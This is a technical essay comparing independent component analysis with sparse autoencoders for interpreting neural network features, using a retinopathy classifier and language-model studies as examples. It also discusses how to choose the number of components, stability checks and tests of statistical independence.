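Representing more factors than there are dimensions causes interference, since the presence of one factor looks like a slight presence or absence of others. This interference can be small in a space with many dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

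Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in toy networks, and they write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models. They point out that single units can respond to several unrelated things even when a network has enough units for all its factors, although such responses are often cited as evidence for superposition.

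ICA can handle some kinds of superposition. Suppose four factors are represented as two pairs of opposite directions in two dimensions, so that the features are $f_1 = s_1 - s_2$ and $f_2 = s_3 - s_4$. If the factors are independent, the features are two independent non-Gaussian sources, and ICA recovers both. Each component then carries one factor on its positive side and another on its negative side. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks represented factors in such pairs over a wide range of sparsity, so the practical limit for ICA may be closer to two factors per dimension than one. An analyst should therefore examine both sides of a component. The maps in the retinopathy study show only the negative side.

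### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the directions and the nonlinear step together. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, each column of a matrix $D$ is a direction of length one. The matrix is the dictionary, and it may have many more columns than $f$ has entries. The SAE computes

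$$c = \text{ReLU}(D^T f + \beta), \qquad \hat f = D c$$

where $\beta$ is a vector of learned constants. Training adjusts $D$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\|f - \hat f\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

averaged over the data. The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding $f$. The other term penalises total activity, which drives most entries of $c$ to zero for any given input. With $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as the dictionary and $\beta = 0$, this is the step that produced the table.

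ICA has no reconstruction term to trade off, and its components reproduce the features exactly if the analyst keeps all of them. An SAE usually loses some information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a small language model with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The sparsity penalty also makes every active value too low. If a single direction is present with strength $a$, the loss is lowest at $c = a - \alpha/2$.

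On the other hand, SAE entries can be correlated, whereas ICA makes its components uncorrelated. This could give SAEs an advantage for lesions, which tend to occur together.

The analyst also has to choose the dictionary size and $\alpha$. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction worsened smoothly as they raised $\alpha$, with no sharp change in the trade-off. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations into sparse parts.

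Despite these differences, the two methods search for similar directions. Sparse factors are strongly non-Gaussian (a factor present in 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 95), so a search for non-Gaussian directions should favour them. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the kurtosis of directions in three language models. Random directions were close to Gaussian. SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, although SAEs are not trained to maximise it, and ICA directions had the highest.

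### Overcomplete ICA

Overcomplete ICA keeps the model $x = Ms$ but allows more sources than observed variables. The mixing matrix $M$ then has more columns than rows and no inverse, so no unmixing matrix $W$ can recover the sources. Finding the columns of $M$ and working out the sources for each observation become two separate problems.

In the three-factor example, an analyst can find the columns from skewness, a measure of lopsidedness based on the third power. At an angle $\theta$ from $d_1$, the skewness is $1.69\cos 3\theta$, which peaks at exactly 0, 120 and 240 degrees. These peaks give all three columns if the analyst no longer requires the directions to be perpendicular.

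Working out the sources is harder because there are three unknown amounts and only two numbers. Since $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, adding the same amount to all three factors leaves $f$ unchanged. The usual way to choose among the possible answers is to take the sparsest. For the image with bleeding and deposits, the possible non-negative answers are $(1+t, 1+t, t)$ for any $t \geq 0$, and the sparsest is $(1, 1, 0)$, which is correct. The single ReLU step returned only half of each amount. Older dictionary-learning methods solve this problem separately for every input. Barez and colleagues explain that SAEs use one pass through an encoder instead because the older approach is too slow for large language models.

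Overcomplete ICA therefore needs the same assumption as an SAE, that features are sparse. Zhou and Klindt's sparse recovery theorem gives conditions under which the sparse solution is unique. Full independence, which ordinary ICA relies on, can't replace sparsity here because it doesn't determine which of the possible solutions belongs to a particular image.

### Two comparisons on language models

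The published comparisons of ICA with SAEs apply ordinary ICA to language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the methods on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 numbers per token. They gave the SAE twice as many directions as dimensions and ran ICA on about 4 million activations. To score a direction, they had GPT-4 read text fragments that activated it strongly and describe what it responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity on ten other fragments, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They scored 150 directions per method.

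The SAE's directions scored far higher than ICA's in the early layers, about the same in layer 4 and only slightly higher in the last layer. ICA scored higher than PCA, random directions and the model's own coordinates. Part of the SAE's lead could have come from the ReLU, which lets an SAE entry be zero on most inputs, while an ICA component is always nonzero. When the team tested this by allowing only a fixed number of ICA components to be active on each token, the gap narrowed only slightly.

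The SAE's lead is little evidence of whether factors outnumber dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and these scored about as well as the larger ones. So having more directions than dimensions doesn't explain why the SAE's directions were easier to describe. The larger SAEs mainly reconstructed the activations more accurately.

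Liu and Han argue that ICA did badly in earlier work because of the software. The standard FastICA program stops only when every component has settled, and a few tokens with very large vectors can prevent that. On GPT-2 Small, with a million activations per layer, FastICA on the raw data settled in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han divided each vector by its length and accepted a fit once 95% of the components had settled, which raised the total to 10 layers. For the remaining layers, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by repeating the Pythia comparison with this procedure.

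They then tried to label 150 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Annotators were highly confident of the label for 127 of them. A second expert wrote new sentences that should or should not activate each of these 127 components, and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. This is good evidence that people can describe what ICA components respond to. But the sample included only components that had settled, and the audit didn't include a matching set of SAE directions, so we can't use it to rank the two methods.

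Two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, do compare them.

- In sparse probing, the benchmark picks the few directions that best separate one kind of text from the rest, such as world news from other news, and trains a linear classifier on those alone. ICA was competitive with publicly released SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On one Gemma layer it also beat smaller SAEs.
- In targeted probe perturbation, the benchmark sets the directions most associated with one class to zero and checks whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the others. ICA did better when the number of removed directions was small or medium. With more removed, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it.

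Liu and Han caution that the results of the perturbation test can depend on its settings. They attribute the crossover to the SAE having many more directions than ICA, so that removing the same number from each uses up a much larger share of ICA's. This is an effect of the counting limit, which matters only once the edits become large.

The methods also find different directions. Among the audited components, the median cosine between a component and its closest SAE direction was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. That is far from a match but well above chance. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the best match among 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.16.

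The two papers used different models, fitting procedures and tests, so they conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that a well-fitted ICA finds many directions that people can describe and use, even in models where researchers widely suspect superposition, but neither paper shows that these directions are the model's real factors.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

SAEs have weaknesses of their own. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent and clear features tend to recur more consistently than rare ones. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the features may almost never activate.

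A dictionary entry can also fail to respond where it should. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words that start with S that does not respond to "short", because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed part of the first entry's direction. In a dictionary for retinal images, an entry for haemorrhages might fail to respond to large ones if those had their own entry. A doctor who read the general entry as a measure of bleeding would then miss the worst cases.

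Because SAEs are unstable, it is risky to judge ICA against one. A component with no counterpart in one SAE may have one in another. But ICA isn't automatically more stable, since it also starts from random weights and has a unique answer only if its model holds. Liu and Han label components as stable when they have settled within a run, which doesn't show that a second run would find them again.

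### From tokens to pooled image features

ICA can't return more components than dimensions, wherever the vectors come from, but sparsity is less certain to carry over to images. Each last-layer feature in the retinopathy network is an average over 16 positions in the picture. If a pattern appears at each position with probability 5%, independently of the others, it appears somewhere in 56% of pictures, and the excess kurtosis of its average is $15.1/16$, or about 0.9. A ResNet-50 on images of the usual size averages over 49 positions, so the same pattern would appear in 92% of pictures, with an excess kurtosis of about 0.3. Real patterns cluster, so the effect is usually smaller, but averaging still makes common local patterns less sparse and closer to Gaussian, which weakens the signal for both ICA and SAEs. Factors that belong to a whole picture, such as an underwater scene, can stay sparse.

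Liu and Han's recipe divides each vector by its length. This removes outliers in language models, but in a classifier the length may carry information. If doubling the amount of every lesion in an eye doubles its feature vector, the mild eye and the severe eye have the same vector after the division.

Neural collapse is another difference, because it occurs in the pooled input to a classifier's readout, whereas the comparisons used layers throughout the language models. If the features were fully collapsed, an SAE could reconstruct each image's features from one active entry for its class, so it would recover no more detail than ICA.

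Work on image classifiers themselves gives only indirect evidence about the count. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained SAEs on small convolutional networks and on a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of all the activity in the dictionary. If 100 entries are equally active, $F$ is 100. If one entry has half of the activity and the other 99 share the rest equally, $F$ is about 20. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives their measure of superposition, with values above 1 meaning more effective features than units.

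The team used the measure to study adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. In small networks that distinguished only two classes, this training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, although networks with many units could still gain features. The number of features therefore depends on both the task and the size of the network, so a conclusion about one classifier may not hold for another.

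These results don't show how many factors a last layer holds. Bereska and colleagues treated each position in the picture as a separate sample, so they counted features before pooling. They also recommend comparing counts with each other rather than reading them as absolute numbers, because the counts depend on the SAE. On an artificial task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, because the SAE split single features into finer pieces.

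### Sixty-four features and two thousand

The objection that features outnumber dimensions is weak against ICA on all 64 dimensions of the retinopathy network's last layer. The grading scale lists only six signs, so 64 dimensions are probably enough even with deposits, camera differences and blur added. The ten principal components that held 99% of the variance are probably enough too, if each sign has a direction of its own.

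The classifier-visible subspace has even less room, with at most four dimensions for five grades, so six signs can't each have a separate dimension there. Sparsity might help separate the signs in eyes that show only one or two, but severe eyes tend to show several at once. If the network has merged the signs into one severity number, neither an SAE nor ICA can separate them.

Superposition is more plausible in an ImageNet classifier. The classifier has to distinguish 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the useful properties (textures, body parts, wheels, backgrounds) could easily number in the thousands. Most of them are absent from most pictures. If a ResNet-50 stored 10,000 factors in its 2,048 features, at most 4,096 of them could have their own side of an ICA component, because ICA finds at most 2,048 components and each has two sides. Nobody has established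 that a ResNet-50 stores that many, but failing to find a factor among its ICA components would be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

The tightest limit in the retinopathy study was the analysts' choice to keep three components. With only three, ICA could not have returned six separate signs even if the network had stored each one along its own axis.

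## What the chosen number of components measures

De la Torre and colleagues kept three components because that was the smallest number that left the kappa close to the original network's. Yet they write of "three possible independent causes", which would make $n$ the number of causes.

The formula chooses the number of components, $n$, that minimises the difference in validation kappa between the reduced model and the full one. Keeping all 64 components would bring this difference to zero, and the formula has no penalty for extra components. The preference for few components comes from the authors' judgement of how much loss is acceptable.

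### The same kappa from principal components

Standard ICA software reduces the data before it looks for anything independent. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.FastICA*, the documentation of a widely used Python implementation, a request for $n$ components makes the program project the data onto the first $n$ principal components. scikit-learn's *fastica function* lists the two steps as separate matrices. For 64 features, $K$ is an $n$-by-64 matrix that projects and whitens, and $W$ is a square $n$-by-$n$ matrix that does the unmixing. With $p$ for the whitened principal components,

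$$p = K(f - \bar f), \qquad s = Wp$$

$W$ is an invertible change of axes, so a linear classifier can absorb it into its weights. Weights $B$ on the independent components $s$ give the same scores as weights $BW$ on the principal components $p$. Without a penalty on the weights, the best classifiers on $s$ and $p$ therefore make the same predictions and have the same kappa.

If the retinopathy team used software of this kind, three principal components would also have reached 0.790. The rule would have picked the same $n$ even if the components were strongly dependent. The test measures how well the $n$ directions of largest variance predict the grade.

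Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2006), in *Equivalence of some common linear feature extraction techniques*, made this argument to explain why studies of image recognition disagreed about whether ICA beat PCA. They tested it on 400 photographs of 40 people, using a classifier that labels each new face with the name of the nearest known face. FastICA and whitened PCA performed equally well with anything from 5 to 200 components, as expected, since rotation doesn't change distances. Yang, Zhang and Yang (2005), in *Is ICA Significantly Better than PCA for Face Recognition?*, also concluded that the ICA step itself had little effect on recognition.

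Vicente and colleagues list some exceptions, including ICA algorithms whose output is not a rotation of the whitened data, such as Comon's, which rescales the components. Rescaling changes distances, but an unpenalised linear classifier can undo it, as it can any invertible map. With a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, a rotation would affect the classifier, because the penalty favours classifiers that use few components and a rotation changes how many they need.

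The choice of axes also matters when only some of the components are kept. When Vicente and colleagues reduced the faces to 5, 10 or 20 components and searched for the best subset of one, two or three, ICA and PCA gave different results, though neither was consistently better. The retinopathy team could have run a similar test by comparing the best three of ten independent components with the best three of ten principal components.

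Variance is a poor guide to the number of causes. Suppose a network has two features, one that follows blur with a standard deviation of 10 and one that follows severity with a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component is blur, which doesn't help predict the grade, so the rule returns $n = 2$ although only severity matters. Doubling the severity feature and halving its readout weights would leave the scores unchanged. After four such changes, severity has the larger variance, so the rule returns $n = 1$.

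### Extraction from the full space

The 2018 study doesn't name its software. It cites Hyvärinen's 1999 paper on FastICA for calculating $W$, but that doesn't establish whether the team first reduced the data to $n$ principal components. De la Torre Gallart doesn't clarify this in the thesis either.

The alternative is to whiten all 64 dimensions and extract only $n$ components. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* describes a MATLAB package, built on FastICA, that has separate settings for the number of dimensions PCA keeps and the number of components extracted, so an analyst can keep 64 dimensions and extract three components, or even one per run. Scikit-learn's option to find components one at a time does not have this effect, because scikit-learn first projects the data onto $n$ principal components with or without that option.

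When ICA extracts components from the full space, it selects the subspace by non-Gaussian shape, so the resulting kappa can differ from PCA's. The test then does depend on ICA, but $n$ still isn't a count of causes. Suppose three camera faults each affect 1% of photographs. Each fault has an excess kurtosis of about 95, more than twice the value for "grade 4 or not" in the training data. A search based on kurtosis could find all three faults before anything related to disease, and the rule would then return an $n$ of at least four.

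When ICA extracts components one at a time from a fixed space, they don't depend on how many more the analyst requests. But if the data are first reduced to $n$ principal components, every component depends on $n$, because each value of $n$ gives ICA a different space to rotate. A 2019 review of ICA in cancer research, *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets*, warns that the choice of $n$ affects the definition of all the components. The component that followed lesions at $n = 3$ might therefore have no exact counterpart at $n = 4$.

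### At most four directions for five grades

The number of classes sets a limit of its own. Since only the differences between scores matter, one can subtract the grade-0 score from all five, which leaves zero for grade 0 and four other numbers:

$$(a_k - a_0)\cdot f + (b_k - b_0), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

Here $a_k$ is the readout's row for grade $k$ and $b_k$ is its constant. These four weighted sums determine every probability and every predicted grade. A classifier with $C$ classes has $C - 1$ such sums. Zhou and Klindt's theorem imposes the same limit by centring the rows of the weight matrix.

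Anyone can therefore compress this network's 64 features to four numbers and keep the kappa of 0.800 exactly, without running ICA or PCA. The same is true of every five-class network with a linear readout, however many kinds of lesion underlie the grades. Compared with these four numbers, the reduction to three components saves one dimension and lowers kappa by 0.010.

De la Torre and colleagues also describe an earlier classifier that only separated grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4. With these coarser labels, a single direction is always enough, so the smallest sufficient $n$ would fall to one even though the eyes would have the same lesions. ICA and PCA may need more than $C - 1$ components, but only because the directions they produce don't depend on the readout.

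### Five grades along one line

Ordered grades can need even fewer dimensions. In the earlier example of a last layer that holds only a severity number $s$, grade $k$ gets the score $ks - k^2/2$. The score for grade $k+1$ minus the score for grade $k$ is $s - k - \tfrac12$, so the boundaries between grades are at $s = 0.5$, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

| Severity $s$ | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Predicted grade |
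|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −6.8 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −3.2 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 3.9 | 0 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 4 |

The boundaries can be unevenly spaced. For any increasing thresholds $t_1$ to $t_4$, the scores $ks - (t_1 + \dots + t_k)$ place the boundaries at those thresholds. The earlier layers can compute $s$ from haemorrhages, deposits, new vessels and any number of other signs. The smallest sufficient $n$ is one regardless of the spacing or the number of signs.

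The retinopathy network probably doesn't reduce everything to one such number. If it did, the lead of each higher grade over each lower one would grow with severity. But grade 1 outscores grade 0 by 366.9 in the grade-3 eye from the 2018 study and by only 222.2 in the grade-4 eye from the thesis, while grade 4's lead over grade 3 rises from −44.0 to 35.8. If both sets of scores come from the same trained network, it uses at least two directions. The second could be something other than a kind of lesion, such as image sharpness, if blurred photographs produce weaker features and therefore smaller leads.

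### Explained variance and information criteria

Other rules for choosing $n$ don't use the labels. The simplest keeps enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, and at 99% it gives ten for the retinopathy features. The broken-stick rule ranks the components by their share of the variance and compares them with the average lengths, also ranked, of the pieces of a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are features. It keeps components until one falls short. With 64 features, the largest piece averages 7.4% of the stick and the next 5.9%. Parallel analysis instead compares the components' variances with those from random, uncorrelated data of the same size. All three rules estimate how many directions stand out by their variance, given the features' existing scale.

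Information criteria start from a model of the data. Probabilistic PCA assumes that $n$ hidden Gaussian variables generate the features through a linear map, with noise of equal variance added in every direction. Adding hidden variables never worsens the best fit, so the criterion subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The penalty is 1 for Akaike's criterion (AIC) and $\tfrac12 \ln T$ for the Bayesian criterion (BIC), where $T$ is the number of photographs.

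Going from three to four components adds 61 parameters. With 75,650 photographs, BIC favors the fourth component only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 343, or 0.0045 per photograph. A direction whose variance exceeds the noise level by 14% would be enough to justify the fourth component. Noise in real features is unlikely to be equal in every direction, so with this much data BIC would probably keep many more than three components. Because the hidden variables are Gaussian, the model has no preferred axes, and its $n$ doesn't measure independence.

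### Stability over repeated runs

Stability methods assess the components themselves. FastICA starts from random weights, and Himberg and Hyvärinen use this randomness in *Icasso* to find out which components to trust.

1. Run FastICA many times, with a new random start each time, a new bootstrap sample of the data (drawn with replacement), or both.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of components, from all runs, by their absolute correlation.
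3. Group similar components into clusters.
4. Score each cluster by its average internal similarity minus its average similarity to components outside it. A component that returns unchanged in every run and is uncorrelated with the rest scores 1.

Rerunning the algorithm from new starting points shows whether it gets stuck in different local optima, and bootstrap samples can be used to measure how much the result depends on the particular data. For retinal photographs, the bootstrap should draw patients rather than single photographs, because a patient's two eyes resemble each other.

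Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on 122-channel brain recordings that contained the same kinds of disturbance as the earlier example, including the digital watch. They reduced the data to 20 dimensions and ran FastICA 15 times. The known disturbances were among the most stable components. One equally stable component had no known explanation, so an analyst can't tell what a component is from its stability.

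The test doesn't determine the number of components either. In a single run, indices meant to find the natural number of clusters gave 9, 12 and 21, and two more gave 2 in every experiment. Himberg and Hyvärinen leave the choice to the user.

Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, used stability to choose the number of components, $n$, automatically for measurements of gene activity in tumours. For each $n$ from 2 to 100, they reduced the data to $n$ principal components, ran ICA 100 times and ranked the components by stability. Stability declined fairly evenly down the ranking at low $n$, but at high $n$ the ranking ended in a long tail of unstable components. They fitted one line to each pattern and took the point where the lines cross as the best $n$.

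They applied the rule to 37 datasets with 13,027 tumour profiles in all. The components it kept explained between 45% and 75% of the variance, far below the usual cut-offs for PCA. For the largest breast cancer dataset, the rule gave $n = 29$, but known biological signals appeared at very different values:

- A component for connective-tissue cells called myofibroblasts appeared reliably above $n = 7$, and became less stable above 45.
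- A component for inflammation appeared reliably only above $n = 38$, beyond the recommended number.
- A component for the immune system appeared at $n = 4$. From $n = 30$, it split into several components for more specific immune signals.

The immune system example suggests that, in the retinopathy classifier, a component that follows lesions in general at $n = 3$ might split into separate components for haemorrhages and deposits at $n = 10$, if the last layer distinguishes them. Both descriptions could be correct at their own level of detail, in which case there is no single correct number of causes. De la Torre and colleagues published maps only for $n = 3$.

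McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021), in the later paper *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, computed components over a range of values of $n$ in four gene datasets, and still call the choice of $n$ an open question. A stricter test is whether components recur in separate data. Hyvärinen's program ISCTEST checks for components shared between people or recording sessions after a separate ICA on each. For retinal classifiers, the separate data would come from different hospitals or separately trained networks.

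### Held-out likelihood

One can also choose $n$ by how well the ICA model predicts new feature vectors. The analyst whitens the features to $d$ dimensions, models $n$ of them as non-Gaussian components and the rest as Gaussian, and fits the model to some of the photographs. For each remaining photograph, with whitened features $z$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(w_i \cdot z) + \sum_{j=n+1}^{d} \log \varphi(w_j \cdot z)$$

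where the $w$'s are perpendicular directions of length one, $p_i$ is the fitted density of component $i$ and $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The second sum is essential. Without it, a model with three components would describe three dimensions and one with four would describe four, and their likelihoods would not be comparable.

Each extra component adds the average of $\log p_i - \log\varphi$ over the new photographs. If the fitted density is correct, this average is the component's negentropy, so the method counts the directions whose non-Gaussian shape recurs in new data. The count includes directions for classes, lesions and camera faults alike.

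### Components that come from single images

The held-out test also guards against overfitting. In ICA, overfitting typically produces a spike, a component that is large for one image and close to zero for the others. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) demonstrates such spikes in artificial signals and brain recordings. The spikes arise when there are too few samples or a lot of noise.

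Even if the features are pure Gaussian noise in $d$ whitened dimensions, with no structure to find, the algorithm can point its weight vector at one image. A whitened vector has an average squared length of $d$, so the component's value for that image is about $\sqrt d$. That image alone then adds about $d^2/T$ to the average fourth power over $T$ images. This is a harmless 0.05 with 64 features and 75,650 photographs, but about 80 with the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and 50,000 images. Even with ImageNet's full training set of about 1.28 million images, it is 3.3, slightly more than the excess kurtosis of a Laplace source. The $\log\cosh$ contrast reduces the problem.

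Real sources also become harder to detect as the number of dimensions grows. *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (Xiao, Bai and Calhoun, 2026) proves that the kurtosis signal weakens in proportion to the effective number of sources in the mixture. An even mixture of 64 Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of $3/64$, or about 0.05. With 1,000 images, the sampling error of kurtosis is about 0.15, so kurtosis gives almost no guidance to a search that starts from such a mixture.

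Reducing the dimensions first helps with both problems, and spikes were unlikely to trouble the retinopathy team, which used only three dimensions. But the reduction can remove or blend real sources. *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by principal component analysis* (Artoni, Delorme and Makeig, 2018) found that it lowered the quality of ICA on electrical recordings from the scalp. An analyst with enough images is safer keeping more dimensions and checking every component on new images.

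### Compression

The performance rule does suit one purpose, shrinking the last layer without losing accuracy. De la Torre Gallart titles the thesis chapter "Feature Space Compression" and reports a loss of under 2.5% in going from 64 dimensions to three. An ophthalmologist can look at three maps per eye but not at 64. For this use, the team would need to set the acceptable loss in advance and report kappa for every $n$ on photographs not used to choose it. They should also compare ICA with the four score differences, which lose nothing and already have a meaning, since each measures the evidence for a grade relative to a healthy eye.

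## What can be concluded about statistical independence

De la Torre and colleagues say their method locates the "mathematically independent signs of the disease". They calculated the components by minimising mutual information, but do not report testing how much remained. Components can be called independent in four senses, and each needs different support.

| Claim about the components | What supports it |
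|---|---|
| They are uncorrelated | Whitening guarantees this on the images used for fitting |
| They are as independent as a linear map allows | ICA aims for this, but can miss it by stopping at a poor local optimum |
| They are independent | A test on new images |
| They are separate causes | Evidence beyond the observed activations, such as the effect of changing one factor alone |

ICA minimises mutual information without measuring it. In the formula $I = C - \sum_i J(y_i)$, the constant $C$ is the negentropy of the whole feature vector, which is very hard to estimate in many dimensions. The algorithm can ignore $C$ because it is the same for every rotation. A successful search therefore shows that no nearby rotation gives lower mutual information, but not how much dependence remains.

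The components that ICA finds can still be strongly dependent. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, ran ICA on the pixels of small patches of natural photographs. It removed only about 3% more redundancy than a random choice of uncorrelated axes. A spherically symmetric distribution with two parameters also fitted the data better than a model with independent components.

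Hyvärinen's 2013 review, *Independent component analysis: recent advances*, explains why a linear map usually can't make components independent. Independence requires an equation to hold for every pair of functions, which is infinitely many conditions, while a rotation of three whitened components has only three adjustable angles. *Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance* (2013) points out that independent components may not exist, whereas principal components exist for any data with finite variances.

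Components can be perfectly independent without being separate causes. In the earlier two-class mixture, the class axis and the difference between the factors are independent, yet neither is a factor. Separate kinds of damage can also be dependent, as bleeding and fatty deposits probably are. Hyvärinen does describe a method, LiNGAM, that uses ICA to work out which observed variables cause which others. It assumes that the effects are linear and have no loops, and that the disturbances are non-Gaussian and independent. A hidden common cause, such as years lived with diabetes, would violate the assumption of independence.

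### Testing on new images

ICA chooses the axes whose values look least dependent on each other in the images used for fitting, so independence needs to be tested on other images. The network should not have been trained on those images either, because its features may behave differently on its training set. The retinopathy team had 10,000 test photographs it could have used.

The simplest check is the correlation between squared components. If two independent components have mean zero and variance one, then $E[s_i^2 s_j^2] = 1$. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira calculated this quantity for 300 ICA components of word vectors in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024). It was 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, but 0.99 for the dishes component and one about philosophers and astronomers.

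Oyama and colleagues then gave GPT-4o mini the top words of 100 components and asked which of two other components was more closely related to each. It chose the most strongly dependent component 69% of the time and a weakly dependent one 27% of the time. The dependence that remained after ICA was therefore partly meaningful, and not just estimation error.

This check can miss dependence even when one variable determines the other. Let $s_1$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. When $s_1 = 1$, let $s_2$ be $2$ with probability 1/5 and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise, and when $s_1 = -1$, reverse the signs of these two values. Both variables have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is zero, and $E[s_1^2 s_2^2] = 1$. Yet $s_2$ determines $s_1$, because $2$ and $-\tfrac12$ occur only when $s_1 = 1$, and $-2$ and $\tfrac12$ only when $s_1 = -1$.

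An estimate of mutual information would detect this dependence. The usual method divides each component's range into bins and compares the number of images in each combination of bins with the number expected under independence. Chance differences make the estimate too high. *Auditory steady state responses and cochlear implants*, a study of electrical brain recordings, corrects for this by subtracting $(M-1)^2/2N$, where $M$ is the number of bins per variable and $N$ the number of samples. With 20 bins and 10,000 photographs, the correction is about 0.026 bits. The method isn't practical for many more than two components at a time, since three components with 20 bins each already have 8,000 combinations.

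The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids bins by comparing images in pairs. For images $a$ and $b$, let $K_{ab} = e^{-(s_i^a - s_i^b)^2/2\lambda^2}$, which is close to 1 when the images have similar values of component $i$ and close to 0 when they don't. The width $\lambda$ sets what counts as similar. Let $L_{ab}$ be the same quantity for component $j$. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero,

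$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{a,b} \tilde K_{ab}\,\tilde L_{ab}$$

HSIC is large when images that are alike on one component tend to be alike on the other. With a suitable similarity function, such as the one used here, its population value is zero only if the components are independent. In a finite sample it is nearly always above zero, even when the components are independent. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) notes that its distribution under independence is too complicated to give a threshold directly. The threshold is commonly estimated by shuffling the data, as in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019).

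1. Calculate HSIC for the two components.
2. Shuffle the values of one component among the images. This keeps each component's distribution but removes any connection between them.
3. Calculate HSIC again, and repeat the shuffle, for example 999 times.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

*Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that, with enough data, the HSIC permutation test detects any fixed dependence. The proof also covers dHSIC, which tests several variables together. A joint test matters because three components can be independent in pairs but not together, for instance if the third is positive exactly when the first two have the same sign.

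Shuffling assumes that the images are unrelated to one another, so for retinal photographs the analyst should use one eye per patient. Testing all 2,016 pairs of 64 components at the 5% level would produce about 100 false alarms, so testing every pair needs a stricter threshold.

### What a failed test means

A test on many images can reject independence because of a dependence too small to matter, so an analyst should report the size of the dependence as well as the p-value. Even if the ICA model holds exactly, an unmixing matrix estimated from a finite sample leaves the components slightly mixed, and a test on enough images will detect this.

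Even if a test rejects independence for one set of components, another linear map might still produce independent ones. Hallin, Meintanis and Nordhausen (2024), in *Consistent Distribution-Free Affine-Invariant Tests for the Validity of Independent Component Models*, use permutations and resampling to test the ICA model itself, which assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent components. Whitening becomes unreliable with thousands of features, so *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Independent Component Models in High Dimensions* (2026) instead tests constraints that the ICA model places on the moments of the data.

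If the ICA model as a whole fails the test, the factors may be dependent, the network may have mixed them nonlinearly, or there may be more factors than dimensions. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Passing an independence test is weak evidence of independence, since a small sample can hide moderate dependence. Components that return in every repeated run may also still be dependent. *Persistence is not Independence* (2026) focuses on this distinction between stability and independence in a family of time-series models, and treats neither property as implying the other.

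### Independent subspaces

Components that ICA has made uncorrelated are often still active in the same images. Suppose that half of all photographs are blurred, that blur halves the value of every component, and that the components otherwise vary independently around zero. The components remain uncorrelated, but after each is rescaled to variance one, $E[s_i^2 s_j^2]$ is 1.36 for any two of them, whereas it would be 1 if they were independent.

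Independent subspace analysis allows for such dependence by sorting the components into groups. Components may depend on others in their own group, but the groups must be independent of each other. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* explains how this goal relates to ordinary ICA. The total mutual information splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(\text{all components}) = I(\text{between groups}) + \sum_g I(\text{within group } g)$$

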